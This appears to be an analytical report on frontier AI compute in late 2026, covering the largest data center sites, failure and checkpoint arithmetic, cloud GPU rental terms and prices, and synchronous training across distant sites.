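OpenAI had more chips at the end of 2025, and they were more spread out. Four of the sites that Epoch AI lists OpenAI as using were running by then, and Fairwater Wisconsin started running in April 2026. The table omits the sites still under construction.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | End of 2025 (H100e) | Late 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | about 370,000 | 769,000 |
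| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | about 250,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Goodyear | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | about 210,000 | no later figure |
| Project Osmium | Microsoft | OpenAI | about 150,000 | no later figure |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | none | about 450,000 (since April) |

The four sites running in 2025 add up to about 980,000 H100e, or 56% of the middle estimate for OpenAI's fleet. The share of the fleet that can be traced to these sites is lower than that, because Microsoft used some of the chips at Atlanta and Goodyear. The largest site that OpenAI had to itself was Abilene, with about 250,000 H100e, or about a seventh of the estimated fleet.

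CoreWeave's sites are harder to attribute. The company signed contracts worth $22 billion with OpenAI in 2025, but Epoch AI lists no user for CoreWeave's large site in Denton, Texas, and lists Microsoft as the user of another, Helios. These arrangements are often secret, and OpenAI probably uses chips at some sites that outsiders have not linked to it.

The Abilene campus passed 500,000 H100e in May 2026 and reached 1,019,000 on 1 November, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI expects the campus to host OpenAI's largest cluster. Each of its eight buildings holds about 50,000 GPUs, or 127,000 H100e. About three-quarters of the GPUs are B300s and the rest are slightly older B200s with the same 8-bit speed, so mixing the two should slow a training job only slightly.

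OpenAI's largest site, Abilene, now has more H100e than Anthropic's largest, the reverse of a year earlier. It is still a modest share of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's total capacity to more than triple in 2026, exceeding 5.2 million H100e, and Abilene would be at most a fifth of that.

### The largest sites now running

By the end of November 2026, these five sites topped Epoch AI's ranking. The last column is the ratio of the two estimates.

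| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Ranking clusters by power is misleading when they use different chips. New Carlisle uses a quarter more power than Abilene but delivers a fifth less computing, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Abilene's Blackwell chips.

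Colossus 2 leads on both measures, but SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic, which rents part of it, and Cursor, a coding company SpaceX bought in 2026. How much of it SpaceXAI could use for one run depends on how much Anthropic rents and how the rest is split between SpaceXAI and Cursor.

The ranking is also less certain than the precise figures suggest. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW, and New Carlisle's range overlaps most of it. Early in the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

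Large sites open building by building, so a total for the finished campus can be several times what works today. New Carlisle's history, as Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reconstructs it, is typical:

- February 2024: builders began to clear the land.
- June 2025: seven buildings were running, with 300,000 H100e.
- December 2025: eleven buildings, 471,000.
- March 2026: sixteen buildings, 686,000.
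- October 2026: eighteen buildings, 818,000.
- March 2028: thirty-two buildings, 1,746,000, if construction keeps to its earlier pace.

The October figure is an extrapolation. In the most recent satellite image, from June, buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but workers were still installing generators and cooling. Epoch AI applied a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, and added four months for the unfinished equipment. An analyst who wants to count only capacity supported by direct evidence should use 686,000.

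Fairwater Wisconsin has the widest gap between planned and current capacity. It is the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 MW by mid-2028. Its first phase, running since April 2026, held about 450,000 H100e, and the second was due to double that in February 2027. Construction of the second phase had already paused in January 2025. The 2,263 MW figure can't be used to estimate the size of any training run in 2026 or most of 2027.

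### Prometheus, a site without a clear edge

Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, is hard to classify under any definition of a cluster. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of weatherproof tents, ordinary data centers and halls belonging to other companies, spread along the whole length of a business park. Infrared drone footage from 31 August 2026 showed warm roof vents on four tents in one group of six. The nearby gas plant was running at about 69% of capacity, which is what four of the six tents would need. From this, Epoch AI estimated the whole site's capacity at 536,000 H100e.

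Epoch AI had expected much more. In its mid-year list, it forecast 840,000 H100e for late August and gave 760,000 for May, a figure it later cut to 419,000. The 770,000 in the November ranking is also a forecast, which assumes that two gas plants were fully running by 30 November and had brought another eight tents into use.

*Meta Prometheus*, an article in the German technology magazine Hardwareluxx, describes the site's network. Each building has its own fast network, and a layer that Meta calls Backend Aggregation connects the buildings, some more than 100 km apart. Meta keeps the most urgent traffic off the longer links, as it did for Llama 3. Prometheus is therefore one cluster by Meta's description, although part of it lies well outside the business park.

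Meta's target is about a million GPUs, which would be around 2.5 million H100e if they were all Blackwell chips. Epoch AI projects 1.16 million H100e for New Albany by 2028. The distant buildings probably explain some of the difference, and changes of plan may explain some of it too.

Prometheus also mixes different chips. It uses two versions of Blackwell, the GB200 and the GB300, and Meta plans to add Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. The two Blackwell versions have the same network bandwidth per GPU, but the GB200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and the GB300 has 288. If a job gave every chip the same share of the model, that share would have to fit in the GB200's memory. Rubin would be a worse match, because 72 Rubin chips have a rated 8-bit speed 1.75 times that of 72 GB200s. If the work were divided evenly, the Rubin chips would be idle for about 43% of each step.

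For a run in autumn 2026, the sensible count is the 536,000 H100e in New Albany. The lowest defensible figure is the capacity of a single building, which for a tent is only about 29,000 H100e. Including the buildings 100 km away would count chips that can join a run only if the software tolerates a slower link.

### Why a run uses less than its cluster

A company's largest cluster can be much bigger than its largest disclosed training run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, less than a third of the cluster. Meta may have used the whole cluster for something it did not announce.

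Labs can divide a cluster among jobs, and much of a large site's value comes from doing so. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that at the end of 2025 Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. A company that wants to compare many designs may prefer those 23 runs to a single large run. Project Rainier both trains models and serves users.

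Operators keep spare servers switched on so that a job can swap one in when another breaks. Patel and Nishball report that repairing a broken GPU server takes several hours at best and often days. H100s came in servers of eight, but Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell GPUs so tightly that, in their account, one failed GPU or optical link could take all 72 out of service. To avoid this, Meta keeps eight of every 72 GPUs in Prometheus, or 11%, as spares, according to Hardwareluxx. At that ratio, a run on 100,000 working GPUs would need 112,500 installed.

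Without spares, broken machines would accumulate. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips had 48 failures a day and each took a day to repair. On average, 48 units would be out of service at any time. That would be 384 chips if each unit were a server of eight, or about 3,500 if each were a group of 72. Many failures need only a restart, so the real numbers should be lower.

### Failures and checkpoints

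The Llama 3 405B run remains a useful historical baseline for failures. Hardware and software problems together interrupted it once for every 5.8 years of a single chip's work. Before Meta published that record, Patel and Nishball assumed that each network link between a GPU and its first switch would last five years on average. At that rate, a new cluster with 100,000 such links would have its first failure after about 26 minutes.

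Their assumption looks pessimistic against Meta's record, because it implies more frequent failures from links alone than Meta's run had from all causes. One alternative design they describe uses half as many links, each with an assumed life of four years, which raises the time between faults to 42 minutes. With either design, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted more than once an hour on average, unless the software can continue through some of the faults.

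The usual defence is the checkpoint. A job that saves too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too seldom loses more work at each interruption. Let *S* be the time to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the average time between interruptions. Saving takes up a share *S*/*T* of the run. An interruption comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so the job repeats *T*/2 of work once in every *M*, which costs a share *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, and solving *S*/*T* = *T*/(2*M*) gives

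*best interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between interruptions)*

This is Young's formula. Restarting the job takes up a further fraction of the run, equal to the restart time divided by *M*, regardless of how often the job saves a checkpoint.

Scaling the Llama 3 interruption rate up to 100,000 chips gives one interruption every 30 minutes. If a restart takes five minutes and a save takes one minute (both illustrative), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 30), or about 7.7 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take 26% of the time, and restarts take 17%. The table compares this case with faster saving, and with software that survives five out of six faults, so that the run stops only every three hours.

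| Time between interruptions | Time to save | Best interval | Saving and repeated work | Restarts | Total lost | Equivalent in working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 seconds | 7.7 minutes | 26% | 17% | 42% | 58,000 |
| 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 11% | 17% | 27% | 73,000 |
| 3 hours | 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 11% | 3% | 13% | 87,000 |
| 3 hours | 10 seconds | 7.7 minutes | 4% | 3% | 7% | 93,000 |

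The formula is an approximation that works best when saving and restarting take little time compared with the time between interruptions, so the first row is the least reliable.

Practice in 2024 was close to the second row. Patel and Nishball say that jobs usually saved once every 100 steps, or every 200 seconds at two seconds a step. A job on 100,000 chips that failed just before the next save would lose up to 229 GPU-days of work. By then, most leading laboratories avoided much of this loss by having the replacement server copy the model's state from the memory of other GPUs. The copy takes about 1.6 seconds, and the job loses at most one step.

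Without that method, Patel and Nishball argued, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend more time restarting after optical failures than training. With one failure every 26 minutes, this is true only if each restart takes up much of that interval. Restarts have been getting faster, partly because of software Meta built for Llama 4.

Meta's Llama 3 run fits the last row best, with about three hours between interruptions and less than 10% of its time lost. A run on 100,000 chips can do as well if its software keeps most faults from stopping the job. A utilisation figure that includes downtime, such as 35%, already covers these losses, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Spare chips should be deducted separately, because the chip count in the training compute formula should include only chips working on the run.

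## Checking what the rental contract allows

A laboratory can train on a large cluster only if its contract lets it keep all the chips until the run ends. Cloud companies rent out AI chips in four main ways:

- Dedicated capacity is hardware that a provider sets aside for one customer, usually for years.
- Reserved capacity is a number of machines that a provider guarantees for an agreed period, often days or weeks.
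- On-demand capacity is available by the hour with no commitment, if the provider has any free.
- Spot capacity is spare hardware that a provider rents out cheaply and may take back at short notice.

In late 2026, a synchronous run on tens of thousands of chips needs dedicated capacity. The blocks customers can book online are too small, on-demand machines may be far apart on the network, and the provider can reclaim spot machines in the middle of a training step.

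The table compares the four forms using the published terms of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The limits on reserved blocks come from AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, as of September 2026, and Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, as of April 2026. The prices are for one Blackwell B200 GPU at AWS. The block price is from August 2026, and the other three are from or implied by Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, a third-party calculator page from April.

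| | Dedicated | Reserved block | On-demand | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Years | AWS: 1 to 182 days. Google: 1 to 90 days | No fixed end | Until the provider takes it back |
| Notice before it starts | Months or years if the site is unfinished | AWS: 30 minutes to 8 weeks. Google: at least 87 hours for GPUs | None, if chips are free | None, if chips are free |
| Placement on one network | Negotiated, up to a whole campus | Guaranteed for the GPUs in one block | No guarantee | Best effort |
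| Largest size | Hundreds of thousands of chips | AWS: 512 GPUs per block, 2,048 per customer. Google: 640 GPUs per request | Whatever is free | Whatever is free |
| Price per B200-hour at AWS | $6.15 on a three-year plan | $12.36 | About $14 | $3.32 |

The three-year price is only a rough guide to the price of dedicated deals, because it comes from a standard discount plan and large customers negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts.

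### How large a reserved block can be

A customer reserving an AWS Capacity Block chooses a period of 1 to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 26, and pays the reservation fee when booking. The customer cannot cancel, move or split the block. One block has at most 64 machines, which hold 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips. One organisation can hold at most 256 machines across all its blocks on any date.

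These limits are far below what the network can support. AWS places Capacity Blocks inside UltraClusters, which are groups of machines in one location on a single fast network. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, an UltraCluster can grow to tens of thousands of GPUs, all able to use their full bandwidth at once. That figure doesn't mean a customer can book a cluster of that size online.

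The largest run that Capacity Blocks allow is easy to calculate. If a customer filled all 256 machines with B300s, it would have 2,048 GPUs, or about 5,200 H100e. Over 182 days at 35% utilisation, these would perform

5,200 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 1.57 × 10^7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

about three-quarters of what Meta budgeted for Llama 3 405B. At the $14.04 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* in August 2026, the customer would pay about $126 million before the run started. Even this is optimistic, because 256 machines means at least four blocks. AWS places the machines within a block close together but does not promise that separate blocks will be neighbours.

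Google's equivalent, calendar mode, is smaller. A request covers up to 80 GPU machines for up to 90 days, and Google places them close together. A customer can also request up to 1,024 of Google's own TPU chips, or about 2,400 H100e if they are the newest type, but Google promises only to place TPUs as close together as it can.

Google also sells larger reservations with no published maximum size. Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option* recommends them for pre-training foundation models. Customers arrange each one through their account team, subject to availability, and must sign a commitment if it lasts a year or longer.

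With Flex-start, another Google option, a customer's request waits in a queue until enough machines are free, and the customer can then keep them for up to seven days. Google's cluster-management service can automatically request new machines when the seven days are over, but a 90-day run would need 13 allocations in a row. The customer could have to wait for each one, and the last could be in a different part of the network from the first.

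### Why free chips may not form a cluster

On-demand machines are better than spot machines for training in one respect: the provider does not take them back while the customer is using them. CoreWeave recommends them for work that can wait for capacity but cannot tolerate interruptions. However, it is difficult to get enough of them in one place.

Google Cloud does not list on-demand rental as an option for "clustered GPU" capacity, which it designs for large training jobs. Thunder Compute, a competing GPU cloud, reported in July 2026 that Google's B200 machines were not available on demand. The only H100 machine that Google rented on demand had eight GPUs and cost $87.83 an hour, or about $11 per GPU, more than twice the AWS block price for the same chip.

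Even when a provider has enough free machines, they may be scattered across the network. Customers of a shared cluster start and stop jobs at different times, and each job that ends leaves a gap the size of that job. This causes fragmentation, where total free capacity is large but no part of the network has much of it.

Llama 3 was trained in a building with eight pods of 3,072 chips each. If other customers were using three-quarters of every pod in a similar building, 6,144 chips would be free, but only 768 in each pod. A job that needs 4,096 chips could fit in two empty pods, but here it would have to spread across six.

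Spreading a job across six pods slows it because more of its traffic crosses the slower links between pods. Other customers' jobs share those links, so its speed can vary from hour to hour for reasons its engineers cannot see or control.

A provider can reduce fragmentation by keeping some pods empty until a large customer arrives, although it earns nothing from them in the meantime. It can also ask customers to save their work and restart elsewhere. Fixed end dates help too, because the provider knows when neighbouring machines will become free. AWS ends every Capacity Block at 11:30 UTC on its last day, which probably makes it easier to hand whole groups of machines to the next customer. AWS also rents its 72-GPU Blackwell racks only whole or in halves, so small customers cannot break them up further.

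A customer can ask Google to place some spot and Flex-start machines close together by applying a "compact placement policy". The policy does not create neighbouring capacity, so a strict request may take longer to fill than a loose one.

A laboratory that rents a whole building avoids fragmentation caused by other customers. Its own experiments can still leave the free chips scattered, but it can stop those experiments when a large run is ready to start.

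### Why spot capacity cannot carry a large synchronous run

A synchronous job needs every machine to stay available, so its chance of being interrupted rises quickly with size. Suppose the provider has a 0.1% chance of taking back any given machine in any given hour. The chance that all *n* machines survive the hour is

*0.999^n*

For 1,000 machines, this is only 37%. The table assumes eight chips per machine and independent reclaims.

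| Chips | Machines | Chance that all survive one hour | Average time between reclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 60 minutes |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 13% | 29 minutes |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 0.0004% | 5 minutes |

At the assumed rate, spot reclaims alone would interrupt a job the size of Meta's Llama 3 run about six times as often as faults interrupted that run.

The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, and the real rate could be lower. Holori lists an interruption rate of under 5% for the AWS machine with eight B200s. If that is a monthly figure, which is how AWS counts interruptions, it works out to at most 0.007% an hour. At that rate, a job on 1,000 machines would lose one about every 14 hours, which is manageable, but a job on 100,000 chips (12,500 machines) would lose a machine about every 70 minutes.

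These figures are averages over many customers, most of whom rent far fewer than 1,000 machines. Reclaims also tend to come in groups, because a provider takes machines back when another customer wants them. Grouped reclaims interrupt a job less often than independent ones at the same average rate, but each interruption removes more machines. Google gives 30 seconds' warning, according to Thunder Compute, which is too little time to save the job's state if a save takes a minute.

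Fault-tolerant software can greatly reduce the computing time lost to each interruption. In the Llama 3 layout, 16 machines held one copy of the model, so 1,000 machines could hold 62 copies. Ordinary software restarts the whole job when it loses one machine, but fault-tolerant software drops the affected copy and continues with the other 61. It has to complete the all-reduce without that copy, average the gradients over the smaller batch, and later send the model's state to a replacement machine.

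Suppose the provider takes back one machine an hour and each replacement arrives an hour later. If the job keeps running, one copy in 62 is missing on average, so it loses about 1.6% of its output. If every reclaim stops the job, it loses about 27% of its time, even with checkpoints at the interval that Young's formula gives (assuming one-minute saves and five-minute restarts).

But software cannot supply the replacement machines. If the provider reclaimed 0.1% of the machines each hour and none were replaced, only about 115 of the original 1,000 would remain after 90 days. At 5% a month, about 857 would remain, and the laboratory would have to find the other 143 on the same network. Because providers reclaim machines when demand is high, replacements are often hardest to find when a job needs them.

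Low prices still make spot capacity attractive for work that can be split into many independent pieces, such as generating training data. Google advertises spot discounts of up to 91%, but it does not offer spot rental for its A4X machines, which use Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and are the best suited to very large training runs.

### What a large dedicated deal contains

The terms of the largest deals are mostly private, so outsiders usually learn only the total value and sometimes the number of chips or the amount of power. Four kinds of terms matter for estimating a training run.

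The first is the minimum payment. Providers want certainty before they buy hardware, so the customer usually owes money whether or not it uses the chips. Google Cloud customers, for example, must pay in full for the whole period of a standard reservation, according to its *Capacity overview*. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, Stevens (2026) reported the terms for access to B300s as described by Aran Khanna, head of the cloud-commitment insurer Archera: a two-year commitment, a minimum payment, and 25% to 30% of the price up front. Khanna's company sells protection against such commitments, so he has a reason to emphasise how demanding they are. On those terms, 10,000 B300s at about $10.85 an hour each would cost $1.9 billion over two years, with roughly $475 million to $570 million due at the start. The expense of an idle cluster is another reason laboratories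 keep their chips busy with smaller jobs between large runs.

Delivery dates matter even more, because a provider that builds a campus for a customer normally hands it over building by building, as happened at New Carlisle. The contract's value covers every building for the whole term, so it is a poor guide to the number of chips available on a given date.

CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI total $22 billion. If, for illustration, each chip were rented for five years at $1.50 per H100e-hour, one H100e would cost $65,700 over the term, and $22 billion would pay for about 335,000. Dividing the $22 billion by the cost of one year would give 1.67 million, five times too many.

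Now suppose that CoreWeave delivers the chips in four equal batches, six months apart, and sends alternate batches to two sites.

| Months after the first delivery | Chips delivered (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| 6 | 167,000 | 84,000 |
| 12 | 251,000 | 167,000 |
| 18 | 335,000 | 167,000 |

The contract would be worth $22 billion from the day the companies signed it, but the largest site would have only a quarter of the chips for the first year and never more than half. The real contracts may have a different schedule and different sites, but the calculation for any deal needs the price, the term, the delivery dates and the locations.

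The same caution applies to Amazon's total. Mint's *Amazon's cloud is nearly sold out through 2027* reported that Amazon had disclosed more than $225 billion in future revenue commitments for its Trainium chips, including agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. At AWS's public block price of $2.24 an hour for a Trainium2, that would pay for about 11 million chip-years, or roughly nine years of running all the chips now at New Carlisle. Large customers probably pay less, which would raise that figure. The total also covers several customers and probably later generations of chips, so it does not show how many Trainium chips any one laboratory can use together.

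The provider's right to substitute is easier to overlook. If the contract promises a certain amount of computing but lets the provider choose the site, the provider can supply chips at several locations. If it can also replace delayed chips with a newer type, the customer may end up with a mixture that is awkward to use in one job. A laboratory that wants a very large run therefore has good reason to insist on a named site and a single chip type, even at a higher price.

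Finally, contracts differ in whether a customer can pass capacity on to others, and the standard products give only a narrow right to do so. AWS lets an organisation share most Capacity Blocks among its own accounts, but not blocks for UltraServers, which join several machines by a very fast link. Google lets a customer share a calendar-mode reservation with up to 100 other projects in the same organisation. A private contract could allow resale to outsiders. The tenant's contracted total would then include chips that someone else was using.

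The contract also has to last longer than the run, with time to spare for failures and restarts. Short-term capacity, like the capacity Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026, can still help if it serves customers and so frees chips at the dedicated site for training.

### The rental market in late 2026

Renting AI chips became much more expensive during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The figures came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cited the data company Ornn. AWS raised its Capacity Block prices by about 15% in January (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*) and by about 20% in July (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026).

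The table compares the AWS block prices from August with the market prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The third column converts the market price to a price per H100e, counting each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e.

| Chip | Market price per GPU-hour, 28 November | Market price per H100e-hour | AWS block price per GPU-hour, August |
|---|---|---|---|
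| H100 | $2.95 | $2.95 | $4.72–5.19 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $6.88 | $5.97–6.87 |
| B200 | $9.52 | about $3.80 | $12.36 |
| B300 | $10.85 | about $4.30 | $14.04 |

The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory, and it costs more than twice as much. The price per H100e therefore varies greatly by chip. AWS was due to update its prices in October, so they may have changed since.

Advertised prices can also be misleading. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Dividing a laboratory's spending by the advertised price would give a chip count about 22% lower than dividing it by the transaction price.

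On 1 December, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia GPUs, but they cover only on-demand and interruptible rentals, and laboratories rent most of their chips under other kinds of contract. Google's deal with SpaceX is one of the few dedicated deals with both a public price and a public chip count. It works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the market price of a B300 in late November, so a very large customer did not get an obvious discount.

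Longer contracts usually have lower prices, but the discount may be small when supply is short. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported an October quote of 84,000 yuan per server per month for a five-year H100 lease. A one-year lease in another region was quoted at 87,000, about 4% more. Both quotes come from one market, and neither had yet led to a deal.

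New large clusters are hard to get at any price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS had sold out of capacity for 2026 and had largely sold "all the big chunks" for 2027, along with a good part of 2028 (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*). AWS reserves some capacity for on-demand customers, but engineers have had trouble getting ordinary on-demand machines from AWS and other providers (InfoQ, *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved*, 2026). A laboratory that had not contracted for a large AWS cluster by late 2026 will probably struggle to get one before 2028, unless another customer gives up its place.

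## Training one model across sites that update in step

A laboratory that cannot rent a larger cluster may be able to join the clusters it already has. The most direct way is to train synchronously, with all sites combining their results over long-distance fibre at every step. Google and OpenAI have both released models trained on more than one cluster. There is much less public evidence of synchronous training across sites hundreds of kilometres apart, and even less across sites owned by rival cloud companies, although laboratories' rented chips are often spread across such sites.

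### How sites share one training step

The traffic between chips that share a layer is too heavy to leave the site, but complete copies of the model need to exchange data only once per step. Engineers therefore give every site at least one complete copy and divide the batch of text among the sites, which they call data parallelism. Llama 3's 128 copies worked the same way inside one building. Across two sites, a step goes like this:

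1. Each site takes a share of the batch that matches its speed. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, give the example of campuses with 100,000 and 75,000 GPUs, where the smaller one takes about three-quarters as much text as the larger.
2. The chips at each site compute their gradients and add them up locally.
3. The sites exchange these sums over the long link, so that each site has the gradient for the whole batch.
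4. Each site makes the same update to its own copies, which keeps all the copies identical.

Summing the gradients within each site first greatly reduces the traffic between sites. If each site held 64 copies of the model and every copy sent its own gradient, 64 gradients would cross the link in each direction. With the local sum, only one crosses in each direction, however many chips the site has. Nvidia's training software includes this method, which is called hierarchical all-reduce.

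The time the sites need for the exchange is

*exchange time = distance delay + gradient size ÷ bandwidth*

Light covers a kilometre of ordinary fibre in about 5 microseconds, so distance adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km. The sites also have to exchange the gradient, which takes two or four bytes per weight. How much the exchange slows training depends on the length of a training step. A quarter-second exchange adds at most 5% to a five-second step but up to 50% to a half-second one. The added time is usually less, because the chips can start sending before they finish calculating, as Meta's did for Llama 3.

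### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this arithmetic to a run far larger than any so far. The design puts data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that the grid rarely uses, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. These particular plants probably could not supply that much power, and they serve as an example of spare capacity in general.

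The sites draw 10 GW in total, including cooling, which is enough for about 51,000 Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs, or roughly 9.3 million H100 equivalents. That is nine times what OpenAI had at Abilene in November 2026.

1. Find the total work. Running for 100 days at 30% of the chips' 8-bit speed gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. (A run in 16-bit arithmetic would manage about half of that.)
2. Choose a model that needs that much work. Epoch AI's has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 4 trillion.
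3. Find the length of a step. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens means about 1.8 million steps, so each can last about 4.8 seconds.
4. Find the size of the gradient. It covers all 72 trillion weights, not just the 4 trillion that any one token uses. At two bytes each, that is 1.15 petabits.
5. Find the exchange time. Links of 6 petabits per second need 192 milliseconds to carry the gradient, and 4,800 km of fibre adds 24. The total is 216 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 220, or about 4.5% of the step.

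Each site sends data only to its two neighbours in the ring. The sites split the gradient into 23 pieces and pass them around in both directions. Each site adds its own contribution to a piece before passing it on, and the finished sums then travel on until every site has all of them. Each link carries roughly one model's worth of data in each direction per step. The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond of delay in total.

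The network connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 0.2% of a total that includes around $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Burying the fibre would cost about $53,000 per kilometre and the roughly 120 fibre pairs another $6,700 per kilometre, which comes to about $290 million. Switches account for the other $120 million. Epoch AI left out amplifiers along the route, but they would add no more than about $5 million.

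### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. It assumes the worst case, in which the chips sit idle during the whole exchange, so a run planned for 100 days gets longer by the full percentage.

| Change to the design | Exchange time | Share of a step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 seconds | 4.5% | 105 days |
| Ring twice as long (9,600 km) | 0.24 seconds | 5% | 105 days |
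| Four bytes per weight instead of two | 0.41 seconds | 9% | 109 days |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 1.2 seconds | 25% | 125 days |
| Links of 200 terabits per second | 5.8 seconds | 122% | 222 days |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.22 seconds | 79% | 179 days |

Doubling the distance between sites hardly matters, but too little bandwidth can make the design impractical. The 200 terabits per second in the fifth row is the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and sites linked at that rate would spend more time exchanging gradients than computing them. In 2024, Patel and colleagues considered a petabit per second between regions reasonable to expect in the near future.

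The batch size is the least certain of Epoch AI's inputs. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, adding text barely improves the update. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published research suggesting that the critical size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The DeepSeek-V3 model used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit for the larger model, the run would need 32 million steps of about a quarter of a second each, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing.

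Using a mixture-of-experts model also makes the exchange harder. If the same amount of work went into a model that used all of its 4 trillion weights for every token, the gradient would take only 11 milliseconds to send, and distance would cause most of the delay.

Some engineers are much more pessimistic about distance. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs across two sites. With H100s and 1,000 km of ordinary fibre, training took about 26 times as long as with the sites 300 metres apart. With older A100s, it took about four times as long, because slower chips leave more time for data to travel. They concluded that two sites should ideally be 10 to 100 km apart.

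The two results differ mainly because of how often the job has to wait. Epoch AI's design pays the distance delay once per step, while the simulated job exchanges gradients separately for each layer. If *k* exchanges had to happen one after another, the formula would become

*exchange time = k × distance delay + gradient size ÷ bandwidth*

In Epoch AI's ring, distance delay alone would add 2.4 seconds over 100 successive exchanges, which is half a step. A well-designed job avoids this by sending many layers together or running many exchanges at once. The simulation also assumed that the chips ran at their full rated speed, which shortens the steps and makes any delay look worse. All four of its authors work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and the paper also argues for a faster, hollow-core fibre.

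*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls synchronous training over a wide-area network infeasible unless the network itself copies and adds up the updates as they travel between sites. That is fair for ordinary connections. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit business internet line with a 100-millisecond delay could carry the gradients of only a 560-million-parameter model in one second. The 10 GW design works because it has dedicated fibre with 600,000 times that bandwidth.

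Patel and colleagues expect delay to be the limit in the long run, because an operator can cheaply add fibre to a trench it has already dug but cannot make light travel faster through glass. In Epoch AI's design, delay is only a ninth of the exchange time, so more bandwidth could still shorten the exchange a lot before delay becomes the limit.

### What companies have actually done

The table separates finished models, speed tests and new cables, which reports of multi-site training often treat as the same kind of achievement.

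| Case | Distance between sites | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Not public | A finished model |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Probably neighbouring buildings | A finished model |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Not public | A finished model |
| Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter job | About 1,000 km | A speed test |
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | About 1,100 km | A working link, with no named run across it |
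| WhiteFiber and DriveNets | 84 km | A working link and a network test |

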